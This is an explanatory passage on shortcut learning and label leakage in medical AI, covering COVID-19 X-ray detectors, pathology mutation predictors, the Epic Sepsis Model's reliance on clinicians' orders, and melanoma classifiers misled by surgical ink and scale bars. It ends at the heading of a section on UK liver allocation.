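In 2020, many teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Several had taken the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on held-out images from those sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

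The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap. The first was the size of the network, but simpler networks had the same gap. The second was that pictures chosen for publication may show more obvious disease than those of ordinary patients. But the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

The researchers then altered the images, which gives direct evidence of what a model relies on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions shifted towards the source each marker came from, and shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources' images.

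Taking positive and negative X-rays from the same region did not solve this. Networks trained on both kinds from Valencia also did well on other X-rays from Valencia but badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

The study's most troubling result is that some of the shortcuts, such as the difference in patient position, existed in both datasets, so external validation could miss them. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in both datasets, so a model could use either wherever it was correlated with COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. The exact share is uncertain, because they showed that the models used position but only that a network could use sex.

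In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues looked for shortcuts that cannot be cropped out of an X-ray, namely its overall sharpness and contrast, which depend on the machine and its software. They took X-rays without abnormal findings from 2011 to 2016, altered the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to detect the alteration. Although the training data included no cases of COVID-19, the networks separated positive from negative patients on COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections put together by medical professionals, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

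The team also trained two diagnostic models. The one trained on COVIDx scored a perfect 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. The other was trained on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals in the same months. It scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere, so choosing between the models by their scores on their own test images would have favored the one that performed much worse elsewhere.

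Auditors can also cover parts of an image to see which ones a network needs. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports strong evidence from this method that networks can use irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. The same performance test found no sign of a shortcut in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. This is only weak reassurance, because a network can rely on the right part of the eye but use the wrong feature there, as Zhang and colleagues' results for sharpness and contrast suggest.

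### Beer, refried beans and knees

In all these audits, the disease was visible in some of the images, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's score came from detecting it. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling avoided this problem by having networks predict something a knee cannot show. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* describes how they trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans, with surprisingly accurate results.

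The researchers attribute this to features that happened to correlate with diet in the data, such as the X-ray equipment and marks left by the clinical site. Their networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such clues had little success, because a network that could no longer use one clue began using another.

The model that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays may have relied partly on signs of a patient's sex, which a knee X-ray can reveal, since men and women probably differ in how much beer they drink. Whatever clues it used, its success is a reason for caution about a popular kind of finding. Glocker and colleagues mention networks that predict smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and a patient's pain from knee X-rays. Those links may well be real, but a good score cannot establish them, because a model can also score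 well at predicting beer drinking from a knee X-ray.

### One tumour trait standing in for another

Since 2025, the most important audits have been of models for pathology, the examination of thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Doctors choose some cancer treatments based on the mutations in a tumour, which they normally identify with a genetic test. Developers hope to save time and money by training networks to predict the mutations from images of the tissue.

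One prediction target is a mutation in the gene BRAF. In bowel cancer, this mutation often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. MSI tends to change how the tissue looks, for example by attracting many immune cells. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation from the visible signs of MSI.

Researchers at the University of Warwick tested this in 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at patients who shared the related trait, such as MSI or high-grade breast cancer, according to the university's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. For some predictions, the networks' accuracy scores were just over 80%, while grade alone reached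 about 75%. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell among patients with a similar overall number of mutations.

An independent study makes it possible to put numbers on the BRAF case. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues, in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* (2025), tested a network on 645 patients from cohorts it had not trained on. It predicted MSI with an AUROC of 0.93 and BRAF mutations with 0.78. The patients divided as follows:

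| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 |

The network predicted BRAF mutations no better than a rule that assumes a mutation in every patient whose tumour has MSI. That rule would catch 96 of the 135 mutations (71%) and correctly clear 429 of the 510 patients without one (84%), giving an AUROC of 0.78.

The network had learned a little more than that, because it reached the same score even though it detected MSI imperfectly. Among patients without MSI, however, the AUROCs for the mutations studied were only about 0.60 to 0.70. Training the network without MSI labels made almost no difference to its BRAF score, so it didn't need them to learn the pattern. The team also checked for a cruder shortcut, the pen marks on most slides, and found that the network rarely gave them any weight.

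Whether MSI is the wrong feature depends on what the model is used to decide, as it did with asthma. Gustav and colleagues suggest using such models to choose which patients to send for genetic testing, and the Warwick team also sees a role for them in triage. If the model replaced the test, it would tend to misclassify the 39 patients who have the mutation without MSI and the 81 who have MSI without the mutation. Even if it only chose whom to test, it could miss many of the 39 unless the hospital set the threshold low enough to include them.

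### Race, sex and age

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can read a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, but not whether models rely on race when they diagnose disease. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) comes closer to testing that reliance. It found that altering the training images made race and other demographics harder to detect and also made the models fairer. The two effects may share a cause, but such alterations also change many other things that a network could learn.

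In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that standard pathology models performed differently across demographic groups and that larger pretrained models only partly closed the gaps. A December 2025 study led by Harvard Medical School, FAIR-Path, tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. SciTechDaily reported that accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble telling apart types of lung cancer in African American and male patients, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

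A gap in accuracy can arise without a shortcut. The team gives three causes, and the first two could affect even a model that looked only at the tumour. Some groups supply fewer slides, and some cancers are rarer in certain groups, which leaves fewer cases to learn from. The third cause is a shortcut in which the models seem to identify the cancer from traces of particular mutations, which fails in groups where those mutations are less common.

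Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the study, thinks the errors arise because the models extract demographic information and then rely on patterns linked to it. His best evidence is that the gaps shrank by about 88% when the team retrained the models to focus on differences between cancers and ignore differences between patient groups. However, corrections that work at one hospital can fail at another.

### When is age legitimate evidence?

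Older people break their hips more often, so a model that raises its estimate for an older patient will be right on average. Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether this is acceptable depends on who uses the score. A model that works on its own can benefit from using the patient's age, and in their view it does not matter whether anybody knows that it does. But when a model advises a radiologist, the radiologist also knows the patient's age and may count it a second time.

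Suppose, as an invented example, that 3% of the patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture. Old age multiplies the odds of a fracture by four, youth divides them by four, and a certain faint line in the image multiplies them by 30. An old patient and a young patient both have the line on their X-rays.

| | Correct risk | Risk if age counts twice |
|---|---|---|
| Older patient | 79% | 94% |
| Younger patient | 19% | 5% |

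A doctor who orders a more detailed scan whenever the risk exceeds 10% should scan both patients. But if the model has already used age and the doctor adjusts for age again, the younger patient doesn't get the scan.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a program that combined the image model's score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. It reached an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap. AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk, so it can fall this little even when double counting badly distorts the risk estimates. Real radiologists might do better or worse than the program.

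Their case for letting an autonomous model use age is less convincing, because a developer cannot assume that the link between age and fracture will hold wherever the hospital uses the model. At Mount Sinai, matching patients on symptoms as well as age and sex also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners, probably because staff sent different patients to different machines. A network that appears to use facts about the patient may therefore be using how the hospital routed the patient, which will differ at another hospital. Even a model that uses age correctly will miss more fractures in young patients at any given threshold, because it needs stronger evidence to flag them.

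It is more defensible to give the model age as an explicit input and show how much it contributed to the score. In an example from Badgeley and colleagues, the model shows how much risk it added because a woman is past menopause, and her doctor can reduce that amount if she takes hormone therapy. A network could still derive age from the image as well, so developers would still need to test it on patients of similar age.

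Race is harder to defend as an input. The groups in the FAIR-Path study differed partly in how common certain mutations were, and a laboratory can measure those mutations directly.

### Camera and scanner traces in pretrained networks

Many developers now start from an *encoder*, a pretrained network that turns images into lists of numbers. RAD-DINO, for example, is an encoder for chest X-rays. Cajas and colleagues warn that a shortcut in an encoder can spread to many of the models built on it.

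Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders carry traces of the camera because people photograph different things in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Cameras and image software leave faint patterns in the pixels, and a network can use these to help guess the subject.

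To test this, the team recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 22 different settings. They assigned one setting to each kind of object and varied how often its pictures received that setting. When compression had no link to the object, the setting could barely be identified from the trained network's internal numbers. As the link grew stronger, the setting became easier to identify, and the network became worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. Yet its accuracy rose on test photographs with the same artificial link, so a held-out test would have shown an improvement.

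The damage also extended beyond compression. The same networks became better at revealing the camera's make and whether someone had resized the picture, though the researchers had manipulated neither.

These results concern encoding, so the team also tested reliance. Each encoder had to match a photograph with another of the same thing, taken by a different type of camera. The wrong options came either from the same type of camera as the original or from another type, and an encoder that ignored the camera would do equally well either way. The team trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million web images, and the camera interfered most in those trained on the set with the strongest link between subject and camera settings.

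All of this work used everyday photographs, but Badgeley and colleagues had already seen something similar in medicine. They passed their hip X-rays through a network trained only on everyday images, then looked for the main ways its output varied. The model of scanner used accounted for 59% of the largest source of variation and was the best predictor of eight of the ten largest.

Every model built on an encoder like this can use the scanner's identity. This is dangerous when the scanner also predicts the disease in the model's training data, as it would at Mount Sinai, where the wards had more pneumonia than the emergency department and used a different make of scanner.

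## Why did a sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals follow the doctors it was meant to warn?

Most models that auditors have examined were research models, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when researchers found that its scores rose mainly after doctors had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. Its developer has since released a better version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one in August 2025. It is unclear how often the new version finds patients whom doctors would otherwise miss.

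### How the first version worked

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Treatment works best early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

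Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It built the model using data from 405,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model uses penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps each weight small unless the data strongly support a larger one. The inputs include age, vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses, and medicines such as antibiotics.

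The software recalculates the score about every 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who has evaluated the model at the University of Michigan, describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The university's hospitals set the alarm to go off at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

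With a threshold that low, a doctor's order can set off the alarm. Suppose, with invented weights, that a patient's age, temperature and pulse add up to −4, which converts to a score of 1.8. If an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.5, the total rises to −2.5 and the score to 7.6, so the alarm goes off even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

According to Singh in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labelled cases as sepsis if hospitals had billed them as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Billing practices vary between hospitals, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. This onset time meant that Epic trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which can be after it began. If nobody recognised a patient's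 sepsis, the training data probably recorded that patient as not having it.

### The first Michigan test

Epic's own documentation gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. They used a definition of sepsis close to the one US health agencies use. At a threshold of 6, the results were:

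| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. Press reports that it was "correct 63% of the time" misread the AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients the model found. Only 183 had still not received them three hours after sepsis began. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alarms for each of those 183 patients.

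Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) quotes the company as saying that the researchers tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first, and chose a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

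The choice of threshold cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Hospitals need to choose their own threshold, but while a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, the model would have missed more sepsis cases than the two thirds it already missed.

The definition of sepsis better explains the gap. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic later defended its original choice by saying that Sepsis-3, now an international consensus definition, did not exist when it developed the first model. That is a fair reason not to have used Sepsis-3, but it doesn't make the moment of a doctor's order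 a good target for an early warning.

### The pause in April 2020

The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that it went off too often. At the time, the hospital had not discovered that the model relied on doctors' orders.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a similar rise elsewhere. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alarms rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alarm rose from 9% to 21%.

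Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alarm, the same 953 alarms among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the share to only 14%. The rest of the rise came from additional alarms, and the researchers did not test whether these were correct. Some may have been, since COVID-19 made many patients dangerously ill.

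### What the score knew before the doctor acted

The 2021 test counted the model's scores up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Doctors often act before then, partly because US quality measures reward early treatment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how well the model did before the doctor's first response.

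They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 3,766 (4.9%) with sepsis. They looked for four signs that a clinician had begun to suspect or treat sepsis: orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (lactate can build up when organs are short of oxygen). In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

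If a patient meets the sepsis criteria at 10:00, the median times in the study imply that the doctor ordered antibiotics at 9:05, a blood culture at 9:14 and a lactate test at 9:17. If the model's score then crossed the threshold at 9:20, the alarm would count as 40 minutes of warning in an ordinary evaluation, even though the doctor had ordered antibiotics 15 minutes before it.

Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each hospitalisation and repeated the test with progressively earlier cut-offs.

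| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis, which cannot be early warnings. The second row removes those scores but still includes cases like the imaginary patient's, in which the doctor has acted and the patient does not yet meet the criteria. The third row removes those cases too, leaving only the period in which the doctor could learn something new from an alarm. In that period the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

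Label leakage would produce this pattern. A model that relies on signs of the doctor's suspicion should do well once those signs are in the record and badly before. Leakage can also affect models that predict other outcomes. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model for deaths in intensive care that learns from the removal of a patient's breathing tube. It also describes a sepsis model that learns to associate lactate orders with sepsis and then gets worse when a hospital orders the test more often.

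The results for single orders fit this explanation, though the one for fluids is weak evidence. When the researchers kept only scores from before a blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the order should be a useful signal for the model. When the researchers kept only scores from before an order for fluids, the AUROC was 0.61, barely below 0.62. But fewer than 30% of the sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the criteria. This cut-off therefore removed few scores, and the AUROC could have stayed almost the same even if the model relied on fluids.

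A separate study, described by EHRIntelligence, also found that clinicians acted before the alarm. At alarm thresholds of 8 to 10, they first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

### Leakage, or just less data?

Another possible explanation is that any model might do worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information and the patient may not look ill yet. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

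The scoring method could also have lowered the result. A patient's highest score depends partly on how many scores there are. If a model gave out independent random scores, with *m* for an ill patient and *n* for a healthy one, the highest would belong to the ill patient with probability

*m* / (*m* + *n*).

The typical stay lasted 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others. If scores were random, a patient with sepsis would therefore have the higher maximum score over the whole stay about 76% of the time (268/354). But patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after only five hours. If only those hours counted for them, while the whole stay still counted for the others, that figure would fall to about 5% (5/91). Real scores change slowly, so the true effect must be much smaller. Still, the difference in hours probably inflated the 0.87 and lowered the 0.62, and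 it may be why the last AUROC fell slightly below chance.

In the first of two checks on the amount of data, Kamran and colleagues sorted the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders were on record when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, so the drop was not limited to patients with nearly empty records. But the gap was smaller in groups with more data, which suggests that a lack of data was part of the problem. The check also cannot make the amount of data equal at the two time points, because even patients with many orders at the start of treatment had more later.

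The second check is more convincing. The researchers built a simple model that used only vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and information from past visits, leaving out doctors' orders.

| Scores included | Epic's model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Drop | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The simple model, which had the same shortage of early data and much the same scoring problem, lost 0.09, while Epic's model lost 0.15. If any model would lose 0.09 by predicting earlier, the remaining 0.06 of Epic's loss suggests leakage. This split is rough, because the two models differ in other ways and nurses' assessments may themselves reflect a suspicion of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues conclude that both explanations probably contributed.

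One could test reliance directly by deleting the antibiotic order from a record and measuring how much the score changes, but the researchers did not report such a test. Whether the alarm relied on doctors' orders hardly matters to a hospital using the first version, since the alarm had no detectable ability to find sepsis before clinicians responded to it. It matters much more to a developer, because removing the orders from the inputs would end any reliance on them but would not supply the missing early data.

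### Could a late alarm still help?

An alarm that follows the doctor's first order could still get someone to start antibiotics sooner, because that order is usually for a test. The first sign of treatment was a lactate or blood culture order in about two thirds of cases and antibiotics in about a quarter.

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found evidence of this in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. After the 2024 study, Epic cited other research on the same version that found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

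The mortality figure is weak evidence. Dutta and colleagues explain that it comes from comparing patients before and after a hospital introduced the alarm, in a study that identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who look harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not speed up antibiotics. The benefit may depend on what a hospital does with the alarm, but such a benefit would not show that the model recognises sepsis before the staff do.

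### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can now train the model further on their own patients. The inputs still include medicines given to the patient, according to Dutta and colleagues, who don't specify which ones, so Epic may not have removed every trace of treatment.

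*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. To compare the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
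|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first response | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median warning before first response, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The second row has the important result. The researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

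They also ran the old version on the same patients. Its AUROC before patients met the criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so it looked better at some of these hospitals than in the earlier Michigan studies. Crediting the repair with the whole difference between the new version's 0.92 and the old version's 0.63 would therefore be misleading. But the new version did better at all four health systems and, unlike the old one, kept most of its accuracy before clinicians responded.

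The new version still raises far more false alarms than correct ones, and its sensitivity across all sepsis cases is lower than the reported 60%. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine test. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the model caught 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

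Accuracy was lowest at the two health systems that consisted of a single specialist referral centre, where patients tend to be more complicated. Similarly, the old version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The University of Michigan used the old version for its alarms until it introduced the new one in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the AUROC of 0.63.

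### One score per patient or one per prediction?

The high AUROCs for the second version come from tests that reduce each hospital stay to one score. In use, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and any of them can set off an alarm.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of testing on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The per-patient test used each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, or from the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. The per-prediction test checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

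Suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after arriving, and alarms go off at hours 5, 20 and 38. The per-patient test covers only hours 32 to 40 and records a success. The per-prediction test also counts the alarms at hours 5 and 20 as false, because no sepsis followed within eight hours.

| | AUROC | PPV | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

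Hospitals often silence further alarms for a while after one goes off, to reduce alert fatigue. When the team simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. In the example, a false alarm at hour 31 would have silenced the useful one at hour 38.

The gap between 0.86 and 0.62 probably overstates the effect of scoring each prediction. In the four health systems, Wong and colleagues found per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours at Mass General Brigham. Both used locally trained versions, while Tufts used the general one. The Tufts team also calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so it compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Pooling all the hours instead raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis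 begins.

A per-patient score suits a decision that staff make once, such as putting someone on a watch list. If a nurse has to respond to each alarm, the per-prediction PPV is a better guide to how often the response will be useful.

### A label made partly of doctors' orders

The best evidence that Epic reduced the leakage is how the second version performs before clinicians respond, but these results are hard to interpret because the Sepsis-3 label depends on what clinicians do. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ damage and a clinician had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics.

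In the Mass General Brigham study, Dutta and colleagues evaluated the new version on 198,494 hospital visits and reported no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. For Sepsis-3, however, they had dated the onset to the order for a culture or antibiotics, so removing scores from after those orders could change very little. Lactate is not part of that definition, and when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

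That drop may not be due to leakage either. A measure that combines PPV and sensitivity also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients. If those who remained were mainly patients sick enough to need a lactate test, any model would have a harder time ranking them.

The test by Wong and colleagues is more reassuring, because it exposed the old version's weakness using the same label. But their label is also partly circular. Staff could see the new version's alarms during the study, and an alarm might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which could cause the patient to be recorded as a sepsis case and the alarm to be counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but the effect was probably small. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, and the per-patient AUROCs were similar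 at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, where staff could not see the scores.

The harder problem is patients whose sepsis nobody recognises. Without cultures and antibiotics, they count as healthy under this label, and a correct alarm counts as false. A model could score well by predicting several hours ahead whom doctors will treat. This would still be useful if it led to earlier treatment, but it would not help the patients whom doctors overlook. Researchers would need doctors to review the records of untreated patients as well to find out whether the second version detects them. None of these three studies of that version compared deaths with and without the alarm, which would be needed to find out whether it saves lives.

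## Which other failures were found only after a system was in use?

Three other medical systems were in use or approved for sale before anyone documented their faults. A skin cancer classifier on the European market gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when there was surgical ink on the skin. The United Kingdom's score for donor livers had faults in how it handled cancer and age, and an American care program used cost as a stand-in for illness. Ink and cancer were wrong features in the strict sense, but the faults involving age and cost lie mainly in the outcome that the systems predict.

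### Surgical ink and melanoma

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. A neural network can estimate from the photograph how likely the mole is to be a melanoma. Before cutting out a suspicious mole, a surgeon may mark the skin around it with violet ink.

In *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested whether surgical ink on the skin affects a network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved in Europe as a medical device. Between August and November 2018, they photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) both with and without ink. They also cropped images to the lesion, which removed the ink.

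| | No ink | Ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, while the network detected only one more melanoma. The moles were the same in both sets, so the increase in false alarms is direct evidence that the network relied on the ink. Maps of the pixels that most affected the score also pointed to the ink.

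The AUROC fell much less than the specificity because every lesion in the second set had ink. The scores of moles and melanomas rose together, so the network could still rank them fairly well, but many more moles scored above the threshold. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, the AUROC could fall further, because a marked mole might score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the photographs without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin also raised the scores, or the network did better when the lesion filled more of the picture. The drop from 84.1% to 45.8% is therefore the fair measure of the ink's effect.

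Winkler and colleagues suspect that surgical ink was more common on the melanomas in the training images. That would be a form of label leakage, since surgeons mark the lesions they already consider suspicious. A doctor who photographed a marked mole might then take a high score as independent support for the suspicion, even though the ink had helped raise the score.

Nobody knows how many patients this affected, because the experiment measured the network's scores, not how patients were treated. Melanomas are much rarer in ordinary practice than in the test. If 20 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, the same error rates would give about 156 false alarms without ink and 531 with it. Some of these false alarms would not affect treatment, because a surgeon who has marked a mole has often already decided to remove it. The researchers advised doctors to keep ink out of any image they want the network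 to analyse.

### Scale bars

Dermatoscope images often include a scale bar, which shows the size of the lesion. Winkler, Sies and colleagues later tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network from the German company FotoFinder, on 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to make six versions of each image that differed from the original only in the bar.

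Without a bar, specificity was 87.9% and sensitivity 87.0%. Four of the six bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With the worst, the network classified every harmless mole as a melanoma. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUROC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. None of the six bars changed sensitivity significantly.

A clinic's results could therefore depend on which company made its camera. The cause is less clear than it was with the ink. Certain bars may have been more common on melanomas in the training data, which would make this shortcut learning, or the network may have reacted unpredictably to a shape it had rarely seen. Either way, the bar is a wrong feature, because no doctor would count it as evidence of cancer. The team recommended leaving scale bars out unless developers specifically counteract the effect.

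### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three possible goals for allocating livers: giving each liver to the patient most likely to die without it, the patient who would live longest with it, or the patient who would gain the most extra time. The UK chose the third, which it calls transplant benefit. According to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, a working group began in November 2013 to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it. The group recommended transplant benefit a year later, and NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the scheme on 20 March 2018.

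The Transplant Benefit Score for a patient and a particular liver is

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant,

with both terms counted over the next five years only. The calculation uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the next.

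The score applies to livers from donors who died of a brain injury. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes first to a nearby transplant centre, and the doctors there choose who receives it. These livers are about twice as likely to fail.

### Cancer as a sign of longer survival

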